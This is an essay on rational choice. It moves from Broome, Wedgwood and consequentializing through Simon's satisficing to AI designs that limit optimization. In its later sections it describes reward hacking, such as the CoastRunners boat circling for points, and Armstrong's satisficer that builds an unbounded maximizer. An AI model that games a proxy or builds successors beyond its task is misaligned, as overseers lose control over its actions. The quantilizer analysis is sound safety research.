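The philosopher John Broome argues that decision theory cannot answer this question while staying neutral about preferences. He is arguing against the "moderate Humean", named after David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. According to the summary of Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), an extreme Humean holds that no preferences are irrational, while a moderate one holds that no single preference is irrational by itself but some combinations are, such as those that break Transitivity. The moderate view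 is very close to the neutrality claim.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to run in a circle. But Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore distinguishes four outcomes, which he ranks as follows:

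home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering)

The preferences no longer form a circle, so any four descending numbers will serve as utilities. Most people would accept this explanation, but the same move works for anyone, with or without a good explanation. Three options make three pairs, and if each option counts as a different outcome in each pair, there are six outcomes, each appearing in only one pair. A circle needs an outcome that is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so no circle can arise, and Transitivity does not rule out anything a person could do.

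Broome's remedy is to require people to be indifferent between certain outcomes. If staying at home instead of going to Rome differs from staying at home instead of going mountaineering only in ways that give Maurice no reason to prefer one, he must be indifferent between them, and his circular preferences are irrational. Alternatively, the theorist could count the two as different outcomes only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Either rule restores the force of Transitivity, but it also condemns a particular preference on the ground that nothing justifies it, which Humeans are committed never to do. Broome concludes that a Humean must either become an extreme Humean or give up Humeanism.

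The philosopher James Dreier tries to save the moderate position by asking whether Maurice noticed that his preferences form a circle and whether he cares how the options are paired. If he didn't notice or doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should also prefer staying at home when the alternative is Rome to going mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She feels homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the outcome that needs to be divided according to the alternative, and she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whether or not the alternative to home is Rome. She fails Dreier's test, yet her preferences seem no worse than Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every such comparison, but agents would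 then have to consider a great many impossible choices before they could count as rational.

Mamou offers a simpler defence. Decision theory always starts from a description of the choice, and anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything Maurice cares about, he is irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, the description is incomplete and he is not irrational. The theory determines whether he is irrational under each description, but not which description is correct. Mamou concludes that a moderate Humean can leave that question to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

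This is a good reply to step 5 when the aim is to explain or predict what someone does. A psychologist could investigate whether Maurice minds looking like a coward without deciding whether he ought to mind. The rule would then be to distinguish outcomes by what the agent cares about, which is a factual rule even if it is hard to apply.

The reply is weaker when a theorist uses the axioms to criticize people's choices. Mamou describes a well-known experiment in which 600 people are expected to die of a disease. Most people choose a programme that saves 200 for certain over one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described by the number who will die, most choose the gamble. Calling this inconsistent assumes that "200 are saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome. Someone who cared about the wording would not be inconsistent, so the critic must claim that nobody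 should care about it. That is a judgement about what matters, though an easy one to accept. By the justification test, the axioms are therefore a neutral standard of criticism only for agents whose own concerns already settle which outcomes count as the same.

### Prizes that cannot go into a lottery

Very fine descriptions also create a technical problem, which the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood sets out in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*. Suppose someone finds a career in the army and a career in the church too different to rank. If these are her only options, she regards both as eligible. If the army then offers a second post that is identical except for $500 more in salary, she rules out the original post but still regards the church as eligible. Wedgwood considers the suggestion that preferring one option to another means counting the first as eligible and the second as ineligible.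 On that reading, she prefers the church to the original army post when all three careers are available, but not when only those two are. No utility function that gives each career a fixed value can reproduce this pattern.

The obvious repair is to write the menu into the outcome, so that "the army when the better-paid post was available" differs from "the army when it wasn't", but this removes the lotteries that the theorem needs to derive utilities. The utility of Bangkok came from comparing a sure trip there with gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam. An outcome that includes its own menu can't be a prize in such a gamble, because offering the gamble changes the menu. One can still assign numbers to these outcomes by hand, as Shah does for the robot, but the sizes of the gaps between them no longer measure anything about the agent.

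Wedgwood argues that in ordinary English, a preference is either a liking or a choice. Likings often conflict without being irrational, as when we enjoy someone's wit but dislike their callousness. Choices can depend on which other options are available. Preferring one thing to another could also mean judging it better, usually with some uncertainty. An agent with a 50% degree of belief that a course of action has a goodness of 0 and a 50% degree of belief that it has a goodness of 10 expects a goodness of 5. If preferring means expecting more goodness, preferences will automatically satisfy the coherence axioms, including Transitivity and Independence. But then, Wedgwood says, preference and utility no longer play a role in the account, and a rational agent is simply one that maximizes expected goodness.

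If that is right, the axioms suit judgements about value better than they suit bare desires. This would reverse the usual presentation of the theory, which was supposed to be neutral because it took people's desires as given. Wedgwood's version does not specify which things are good, so it still leaves room for many moral views. But it needs goodness to come in measurable amounts, and Wedgwood assumes from the start that rational choice maximizes a probability-weighted average of some kind of value. Buchak's Rhoda, who gives less weight to gains she might not get, could accept all her neighbour's judgements about goodness and still reject the averaging.

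### Turning duties into goals

Moral philosophers call the practice of moving values into outcomes "consequentializing." To consequentialize a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that an act brings about the best outcome exactly when it is right according to the theory. Dreier's recipe, as Brown (2011) quotes it in *Consequentialize This*, is to build into the consequences whatever features of an act matter in the theory. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the fact that someone has broken a promise becomes a bad consequence.

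The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If everyone's promises count equally, Abe should break his, because two broken promises are worse than one. Most people think he shouldn't. The usual way to represent this view is to give each person a separate ranking, in which their own promises count for more. Suppose that, in Abe's ranking, breaking his own promise has a value of −5 and anyone else breaking theirs has a value of −1. Breaking his promise then has a value of −5 and keeping it has a value of −2, so he keeps it. He would still break it to prevent six other people from breaking theirs. A theory that forbids this for any number of people has to give his own promises absolute priority, which conflicts with Continuity under risk.

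Permissions are harder than prohibitions. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your own pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away relieves twice as much pain, but common sense permits you to keep them. One theory that the philosopher Douglas Portmore discusses handles this with two rankings. The first counts only benefits to other people, and the second counts everyone's but multiplies your own by ten:

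| Option | Benefit to others | Total with your own benefit × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tablets | 0 | 10 |
| Give them away | 2 | 2 |

An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings, so here you may do either. No single utility function reproduces this, because it would have to give both acts equal utility to make both permissible, and then the slightest extra benefit to the strangers would make it wrong to keep the tablets. The permission has the same structure as a preferential gap, so consequentializing this part of ordinary morality means giving up Completeness.

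According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Dreier, Portmore and others hold that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Brown argues that there are limits, because familiar kinds of moral theory violate each of the three conditions into which he divides consequentialism: agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance. Abe's separate ranking violates agent neutrality. Howard has since argued, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, that even a theory with a single neutral standard of value can be consistent with duties like Abe's. Either way, this limit applies to consequentialism but not to expected utility theory, which allows each agent its own utility function.

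The condition about dilemmas does carry over. A woman who has promised to be in two places at once may believe that she will wrong somebody whatever she does. A utility function can give both options very low values, but one will still rank higher or they will tie, and a maximizer that takes a highest-ranked option has done everything the rule requires. The function can also rank failing to apologize afterwards as worse than apologizing, but it cannot represent the thought that she had no acceptable option.

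Matching a theory's verdicts also isn't the same as holding the theory. Brown imagines hiring someone to paint a red house blue, who instead builds a blue replica. He suggests that consequentialists can escape this objection by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximized. The good then depends on verdicts someone has already reached, just as Shah's function depends on what the robot already does. Such a ranking records Abe's duty accurately enough, but Abe could not have used it to discover that duty.

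### Promises and sums of rewards

In practice, nobody gives a machine a utility function over complete histories of the universe. Reinforcement learning usually assigns a reward to each state, or to each action in a state, and adds up the rewards over time. This imposes two restrictions. The state records only certain features of the world, and the value of a history must be the sum of the values of its parts. Brown calls the second assumption atomism and, citing the philosopher G. E. Moore, declines to build it into consequentialism, because two things may each be better than a third separately but worse than it when combined.

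Keeping a promise is a simple case. Suppose Ann may or may not promise Ben ten pounds, and later either pays him or keeps the money. She thinks she should pay if she promised, and otherwise keep it. If each event has its own reward and the rewards add up, her values require:

After a promise: r(promise) + r(pay) > r(promise) + r(keep)

After no promise: r(no promise) + r(keep) > r(no promise) + r(pay)

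The first line implies that r(pay) is greater than r(keep), and the second implies the opposite, so no rewards satisfy both. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies r(pay) and r(keep) by the same factor. The conflict arises because the value of paying depends on something that happened earlier, and a reward for paying alone can't take account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar gap in the traditional utilitarian view of outcomes, which includes only what an act causes and so leaves out whether the act keeps a promise.

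Engineers can fix Ann's case by recording the promise in the state. "Keeping the money while owing it" then has a different reward from "keeping the money", and the contradiction disappears. But someone has to foresee that promises matter, and every independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Thirty promises, each outstanding or not, give about a billion combinations. This is one reason a total, such as the amount of happiness, is easier to build in than a right or duty that depends on what people have said and done.

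In the extreme case, the state could include the entire history, with all the reward given at the end. Rewards could then express any utility function over finite histories, including the twitching robot's. But no state would ever occur twice, so an agent could learn from experience only by treating some different histories as alike. Its design and training determine which ones. An engineer who leaves promises out of the state to speed up learning may have no view about whether promises matter, but the resulting machine can't distinguish Ann's broken promise from an ordinary decision to keep her own money.

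## Satisficing and bounded rationality: is "good enough" a rival standard?

Someone could accept that a utility function records everything she cares about and still deny that she must choose the option with the highest expected utility. She may think she is free to take any of several good options. Satisficing means choosing an option that reaches a set level of "good enough" instead of seeking the best. Herbert Simon set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as an alternative to the economists' picture of a chooser who knows the options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best.

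Simon found no evidence that people can do these calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and look for an option that leads only to satisfactory outcomes. The dividing line is the aspiration level, a term from psychology. Simon tried a version of this on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences of play, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a clearly winning line. In a second paper, in 1956, he concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

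The aspiration level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory options and falls when she doesn't, so it tends to settle where a few options pass and the rest fail. She may also respond to failure by searching more widely, and the more an organism does this, the more persistent Simon calls it.

A person can also have several aspiration levels at once. Simon mentions comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Someone who wants at least £40,000 and a commute under half an hour can accept the first job that offers both, without deciding how many pounds a minute of travel is worth. This form of satisficing doesn't need the completeness axiom, because two jobs that meet both requirements can remain unranked.

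### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a man selling his house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. An obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon's first answer is that the offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that attracting one costs the seller $1,250 in advertising and lost time. He decides on a threshold and takes the first offer above it:

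| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average cost of search | Average proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1.25 | $16,000 | $1,563 | $14,438 |
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $6,250 | $12,750 |

For a threshold t, one more offer improves on t by an average of (20,000 − t)²/20,000, counting lower offers as no improvement. Another offer is worth attracting as long as this average exceeds its cost of $1,250, and the two amounts are equal when t is $15,000. The seller who takes the first offer above $15,000 is therefore maximizing his expected proceeds. If an offer cost only $200 to attract, his best threshold would be $18,000.

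In an appendix, Simon derives the best threshold from a deadline instead of a search cost. Each day, the seller should accept any offer above the average price he can expect if he waits. If he gets one free offer a day from the same range and must sell his house by the third day, he should accept anything on the third day, anything above $15,000 on the second, and anything above $16,250 on the first. But he can work this out only if he knows how likely each offer is. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price and adjust it as he saw what people bid.

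In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) allowed that choosing with an adaptive aspiration level might in the long run be equivalent to optimizing with the cost of search included. He cared that people could choose this way with incomplete information and a reasonable amount of calculation.

### Turning down the better offer

Now suppose the seller has offers of $16,000 and $25,000 at the same time and takes the $16,000. Simon's seller wouldn't do this, because he accepts the highest offer above his threshold on any given day. The philosopher David Schmidtz likewise treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. According to Metapsychology's review of the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Schmidtz holds that someone who stops early to save time may still be optimizing, whereas a real satisficer stops because what she has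 found is good enough.

*We Are Optimizers* describes a test case, "A Perfect Sale", with no search costs. The seller has five binding offers, each 20% higher than the one before, and no time passes between them. He knows all the offers in advance, and his utility is exactly proportional to price. If the lowest offer is $15,000, the highest is $31,104. Search costs can't justify taking the lowest. His utility also rises with every dollar, so he isn't indifferent between the offers, as he would be if it were capped. If he may still reasonably take $15,000, satisficing is a standard of its own and not a way of maximizing when there are search costs.

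Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends the general claim that a person may knowingly turn down what is better for him. His example is an office worker in mid-afternoon who is neither hungry nor full and sits next to a refrigerator of free snacks. The worker would enjoy one, isn't on a diet and isn't worried about spoiling his dinner, but he is fine as he is and doesn't take one. Slote doesn't rest his claim on house sales, and he agrees that economists' satisficers don't refuse a higher bid that is equally firm. He also distinguishes the office worker, who wants enough and has no desire for more, from an ascetic, who tries to have less.

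One might reply that an unwanted snack isn't a good that he is missing, so Slote turns to a larger prize. In fairy tales, a hero with a single wish may ask for just enough money to live comfortably, knowing that he could ask for more and would be better off with it. Readers don't think him irrational, and the tales don't portray him that way, although they are usually quick to show human folly.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, replying to an earlier paper by Slote, objected that a modest wish can have other motives. The hero may fear offending whoever grants the wish, or becoming corrupt or bored if he is too rich. He would then still be seeking what is best for him, with his good understood more broadly. Slote agrees that people sometimes have such motives but sees no reason to assume they always do. Pettit does accept a milder form of satisficing. The philosopher Tucker lists him among those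 who think a person may choose the best option she is aware of, provided it is good enough, even if a better one exists.

Slote argues against the view that a rational person looking after himself must seek his own greatest good. Expected utility theory doesn't require this. If utilities represent preferences, the office worker who would rather not have a snack assigns that outcome the higher utility, so he is a maximizer. So are the heroes who don't want more money, even if they admit that it would do them good. These examples reasonably challenge a common assumption about self-interest, but not the four axioms.

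Accepting any option with an expected utility of at least 50 is a rule that does conflict with the axioms. Suppose A has an expected utility of 60, B of 100 and C of 0. An agent that follows the rule will take either A or B. But if we replace each of them with a fair coin toss between it and C, their expected utilities fall to 30 and 50, and the agent will accept only the second. If its willingness to take either A or B shows that it is indifferent between them, it violates Independence, because mixing both with the same chance of C has created a preference. If it prefers B all along, it sometimes chooses an option it likes less than another that was available.

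### Choosing less for no reason

Suppose a rescuer can press one of two buttons, equally easy to reach. One saves ten people and the other saves only six of them. If saving five is good enough, a satisficing rule permits her to press the second. "Six is enough" might explain why she didn't look for a third button, but it is no reason to press the second instead of the first. The philosopher Ben Bradley raises this objection against satisficing theories of morality, which seem to let people prevent good outcomes gratuitously. If all ten were about to be saved anyway, the rescuer would be permitted to intervene so that four of them died.

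Several contributors to the essay collection also deny that satisficing is rational in itself. In Metapsychology's summary, these contributors (Schmidtz, Michael Byron, Jan Narveson and James Dreier) hold that a person may settle for less only for the sake of the best overall result.

One reply is that people have many goals. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum imagines buying a pair of shoes in the second shop he tries. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens of other shoe shops, that one of them very probably sells a nicer and cheaper pair, and that there is still time to return these. He answers that the shoes are good enough, which seems perfectly rational. A maximizer could give the same answer if better shoes weren't worth an afternoon of shopping. But the buyer may have no fixed rate at which he would trade better shoes for time with his friends. He then has a preferential gap between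 keeping the shoes and continuing to shop, and if neither option is better overall, keeping the shoes isn't a worse choice.

That seems right about the shoes, but the reply rests on the claim that the shopper didn't turn down anything better. It doesn't help the rescuer, who has only one goal and can see which button serves it. Tucker distinguishes the two cases by calling some choices of less than the best "motivated submaximization", and argues that these shouldn't count as satisficing.

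Another reply is that morality can demand only so much of us. A theory that always requires the best outcome seems to require people to give away nearly everything they have. Satisficing versions permit less than the best outcome, at least in some circumstances, so a person who does more than enough goes beyond her duty. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that these versions are no less demanding than maximizing ones. Even if he is wrong, a limit on demands would explain why the rescuer needn't run into a burning building to save the other four, but not why she may press the worse button when pressing the better one requires no sacrifice.

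A satisficing rule also needs to define "enough". Thomas Hurka distinguishes two ways of doing so in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*. Suppose someone's welfare stands at 60 and you could raise it to 100. If enough is an absolute level of 50, you needn't do anything. If enough is a reasonable share of the possible improvement, say half, you must raise it to at least 80. Hurka notes that one can state either view without saying what makes a life good, so satisficing is as neutral about the content of the good as maximizing is. But satisficing also needs a threshold, and the utility function that the axioms yield from an agent's preferences doesn't include one. Someone has to choose it, and that choice is at least partly a judgement about what matters.

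### The cost of thinking

Calculating takes time and energy, so a maximizer seems obliged to take them into account, as the house seller does the cost of advertising. This leads to a regress. To decide how long to think about an offer, the seller has to estimate how useful more thought would be. That takes time too, so he should first work out how long to spend on the estimate, and so on. At some point he has to stop without having calculated that stopping is best.

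The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress by judging programs instead of actions. On their account, a machine is boundedly optimal if no other program it could run has higher expected utility in its environment. Suppose a delivery robot loses one unit of utility for each second it spends planning. One program takes 40 seconds to find the best route, worth 100, which leaves 60. Another takes five seconds to find a route worth 85, which leaves 80. The boundedly optimal robot therefore runs the second program and usually takes a route that isn't the best. It never considers how long to plan, because its designer has already decided that. The designer, though, faces a much larger search over programs, and may well stop at one that is good enough.

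Resource rationality, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, applies similar reasoning to people. It assumes that a person uses the mental shortcut with the best balance between results and effort, given the limits of her brain:

value of a shortcut = expected utility of the choices it produces − cost of the thinking it requires

Many apparent errors may then be sensible ways to save effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such models for AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. Many of these systems now assume that people maximize with random errors, with the probability of choosing option c proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where a higher β means fewer errors. This fits the house seller badly, because his choice depends on the order in which offers arrive. He takes $16,000 if that offer comes before one of $25,000, which he then never sees,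 but he takes the $25,000 if it comes first. A system that compared the two prices with this formula would give the same probabilities in both cases, and could infer from the $16,000 sale that he doesn't care much about money.

Simon anticipated theories like these. He wrote that if one could measure results and the resources spent finding options in the same units, one could speak of the optimal degree of persistence. But he mainly argued that the organism usually doesn't know how many resources a search requires and has no fixed weights for comparing its goals. He accepted that a theorist might build a broader model to judge which of two procedures is more rational, and asked only that the theorist be clear about which level of the hierarchy of models they were discussing.

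The economist Modibo Camara has reached the more radical conclusion that for many utility functions, no method can maximize coherently in a feasible amount of time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his work as evidence that nobody could solve many everyday decision problems optimally. Suppose a foundation must decide which of 100 projects to fund. If each project's value doesn't depend on what else is funded, the foundation can judge the 100 projects one at a time. If projects can help or hinder each other, it may have to compare whole sets of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Clever methods can shorten many such searches, but not enough for the utility functions Camara's result covers.

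An agent with such a utility function could adopt a simpler one, for example by ignoring how projects affect each other. Its choices would satisfy the axioms, but it might do badly. If two projects each lose 1 alone but gain an extra 10 together, funding both is worth 8, yet an agent that judges them separately rejects both. An agent that checks a few dozen promising pairs might find this one. Its choices could then depend on the order in which projects are listed, so no single utility function over sets of projects would describe them, but it would get more of what it wants. This is a problem for the coherence argument, which covers what an agent can lose by breaking the axioms but not what it may have to give up to satisfy them.

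None of these theories abandons maximization. Russell and Subramanian maximize over programs, Lieder and Griffiths maximize over mental shortcuts, and the foundation with the messy search counts as successful because it obtains more utility. But maximizing over algorithms has a practical consequence: a boundedly optimal machine needn't take the action with the highest expected utility, and may not look like a maximizer in any single decision. It also requires someone to weigh the quality of decisions against the computation they take. If a hospital's triage program settles for quick answers to save computing time, its designers have decided how much worse patients' results may be in exchange, which is not only a technical question.

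### Learning to reach a target

Satisficing has also become a method for machines that learn by trial and error. The usual test is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses between levers that pay out with different unknown probabilities. It has to try each lever often enough to learn about it, but every pull of a poor one is a loss. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examine a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, which gives each lever the value

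share of all pulls so far × (average payout so far − target)

and pulls the lever with the highest value. Suppose the agent has pulled lever A 90 times and won 60% of the time, and has pulled lever B ten times and won 90% of the time. Its behaviour depends on the target:

| Target | Value of A | Value of B | If the averages stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | It stays with A |
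| 0.75 | −0.135 | 0.015 | It switches to B for good |
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.01 | It never settles, and pulls A about a fifth of the time |

With a target of 0.5, the agent stays with a lever that meets the target, even though the other looks better from its own records. Under this rule, the agent favours familiar levers when at least one lever meets the target, and levers it has seldom tried when none does. Some animals similarly prefer a variable food source when they are getting less than they need and a reliable one when they are getting enough.

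Shinriki and colleagues tested the rule in 1,000 simulations of problems with eight levers, each with a payout probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. They measured average regret, where regret is the gap between the best lever's average payout and that of the lever pulled, summed over all pulls. In one condition, they set the target halfway between the best and second-best levers. Only the best lever meets such a target, so satisficing and optimizing coincide. The rule then had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing algorithm that falls back on a standard optimizing method when no lever seems good enough. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had already proved that the rule's regret stays below a finite limit with this target. But an agent would already have to know a good deal about the levers to set the target there.

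In the other condition, the target was a payout on every pull, which is practically unattainable, so the agent kept exploring and its regret grew linearly. A version that lowers its target as evidence comes in, much as Simon's house seller lowers his price, avoided most of this exploration and again had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. No one has yet proved that this way of adjusting the target is the best one. The researchers also ran Thompson sampling, a standard optimizing method, as a baseline, but they weren't mainly trying to show that any method was superior.

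Regret is a maximizer's measure of success. By this measure, an agent with a target of 0.5 that stays with lever A loses 0.3 per pull. Michel and Ortner, who devised the original version of SAT-UCB, proposed an alternative that counts only shortfalls from the target, under which the same agent loses nothing. Shinriki and colleagues chose ordinary regret so that they could compare both kinds of algorithm on one scale. That is a sensible reason, but the choice means that satisficing does best in their experiments when it most resembles optimizing.

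They also show that the rule can be read as a way of estimating payouts. The agent's estimate for a lever is a weighted average of the lever's observed payout rate and the agent's target, and the observed rate counts for less as the lever's share of the pulls shrinks. In a separate simulation, they set the target at 0.6 and made the agent alternate for 100 pulls between two levers, which paid out 20% and 80% of the time. The agent could then choose freely, and it abandoned the worse lever. By the formula, its estimate for that lever is about 0.4 after the first 100 pulls and about 0.58 after 1,000, although the agent has learned nothing new about the lever. Expected utility theory separates what an agent believes from what it wants, but in this rule the target is part of both.

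### A satisficer that builds a maximizer

One could try to make a more capable machine satisfice by giving every satisfactory outcome a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0, following Simon's division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. But an agent that maximizes expected utility would then maximize the probability of a satisfactory outcome, and, as with other capped utility functions, this does not limit its effort. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, connect satisficing to expected utility through functions that approximate this one. They give a computer-checked proof that such a function has only one possible aspiration level if its error is always less than 1/2. The proof is sound, but when they average these functions, they add an allowance for the error to the probability of passing the threshold. In one of their examples the allowance is 1, so a 30%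 chance of passing scores 1.3, although the utility function in that example never exceeds 0.95. The score is therefore not an expected utility in the usual sense.

The other approach is to let the machine accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, objected that such a machine may turn itself into a maximizer or build one. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and any plan worth at least 90 is good enough:

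- It could make 100 paperclips on an ordinary machine that works 95% of the time. This plan has an expected utility of 95.
- It could build a new AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. If this has a 99% chance of producing a million and otherwise produces none, it has an expected utility of 990,000.

Both plans meet the threshold. A maximizer would have to choose the second. The satisficer doesn't have to, but the threshold gives it no reason to prefer the first, so its choice depends on something else, such as the order in which it considers plans. "Build something that gets as much as possible" is a short instruction, so a satisficer that considers simple plans first might reach it early.

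The risk also grows with repeated choices. Suppose that one in 100 acceptable plans builds a maximizer, and the machine picks an acceptable plan at random each day. The chance that it builds a maximizer within 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and the maximizer may be hard to get rid of. An aspiration level that moves as Simon described could make this worse. A capable machine easily finds acceptable plans, so its threshold rises until the only acceptable plans left are the few that a maximizer would consider.

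Capping the utility at 100 paperclips doesn't remove the problem. The ordinary machine still has an expected utility of 95, while an AI that built and guarded spare factories to secure the first hundred might have one of 99.99, and both exceed the threshold of 90. An engineer could instead have the agent accept only plans that yield between 90 and 110 paperclips on average. That would exclude the plan for a million, but not a plan to build an AI that makes exactly 100 with the greatest possible certainty.

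## Quantilizers and other designs that limit optimization

Because a modest target doesn't limit how hard an agent tries to reach it, some researchers have tried to limit the search instead. Engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give an agent a proxy, a measure that roughly tracks the real goal. An agent that searches hard for the highest proxy score tends to find the cases where the proxy is wrong.

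### How a hard search finds errors

Suppose an examiner records marks from 0 to 100 correctly, except that for one script in 1,000 she types a random three-digit number. A college admits the applicant with the highest recorded mark. If all true marks are equally likely, the winner's true mark averages about 90 with ten applicants and 94 with 100. With 1,000 applicants the average drops to 68, because there is a 63% chance that at least one mark is a typing error. With 10,000 it is about 50, the same as if the college had chosen at random. The examiner's error rate stays the same, but a larger pool is more likely to contain an error, and the college then selects an applicant whose mark was mistyped.

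This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives examples from machine learning. An agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points kept circling to hit a single boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

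In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the harm from optimizing a proxy depends mainly on how often the proxy and the goal disagree by a very large amount. More optimization keeps helping if huge disagreements are rarer than huge successes, but becomes useless and then harmful if they are more common. The theorems behind this cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because that would require a formula for the real goal. They conclude that developers should put a principled limit on optimization, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

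### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed such a limit in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents her quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It then works as follows:

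1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top until the base probabilities of the actions it has passed add up to q.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 1% of actions in the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in the base distribution.

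The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action in the top fraction has its base probability divided by q, and every other action has a probability of 0. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that the utility function leaves out. If no cost is negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

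Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that from the base distribution. The designers don't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the guarantee fails, because all the harm could come from that action. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability within that limit. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within the limit by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until it has assigned all the probability.

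Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every score is accurate except the highest, which belongs to a disastrous action and omits 10,000 points of harm.

| Agent | Chance of disaster | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
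| 1% quantilizer | 1 in 100 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Maximizer | certain | 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

The 10% quantilizer achieves nine-tenths of the possible gain in score and very rarely causes the disaster. The 1% quantilizer scores another 4.5 points but is ten times as likely to cause the disaster. A maximizer could do better than any quantilizer if its designers gave it good probabilities for where the hidden costs lie, because it would average over the possible costs when comparing actions. Taylor's design is for cases where designers can't provide those probabilities.

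### Repeated choices

Small risks add up for a quantilizer as they do for a satisficer. Over 300 separate choices like the one above, the 1% quantilizer has a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 3% for the base distribution.

Harm that builds up over several choices is a worse problem still. Suppose a trading program decides ten times a day whether to place an aggressive order, and human traders place one 10% of the time. One such order is harmless, but ten in a row crash the market. If the traders' choices are independent, they would crash it about once in ten billion days. But if aggressive orders have the highest expected profit, they make up the top 10% of actions, so a 10% quantilizer places one every time and crashes the market on its first day. The guarantee limits the expected harm from each order but puts no useful limit on the harm from all ten together.

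The program could instead quantilize over plans for the whole day. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely as it is among human traders, so a crash would happen at most once in a billion days. The program would also be much less aggressive. If profit rises with the number of aggressive orders, it would average about three a day, compared with one for a human trader.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, extended the idea to agents that move through a series of states. Kosoy treats the choice as a game in which an adversary attaches hidden penalties to states, subject to a limit on the average penalty that a reference policy would suffer. The agent's best strategy is to maximize

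expected reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's time there to the reference policy's)

where η measures how bad the hidden penalties could be. The agent can earn more by spending its time differently from the reference policy, but it loses by spending far more time in any one state. Kosoy proved that finding such a strategy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization, and that under the usual discounting of later rewards the agent needs to consider only its current state. Unlike a maximizer, it may have to act at random.

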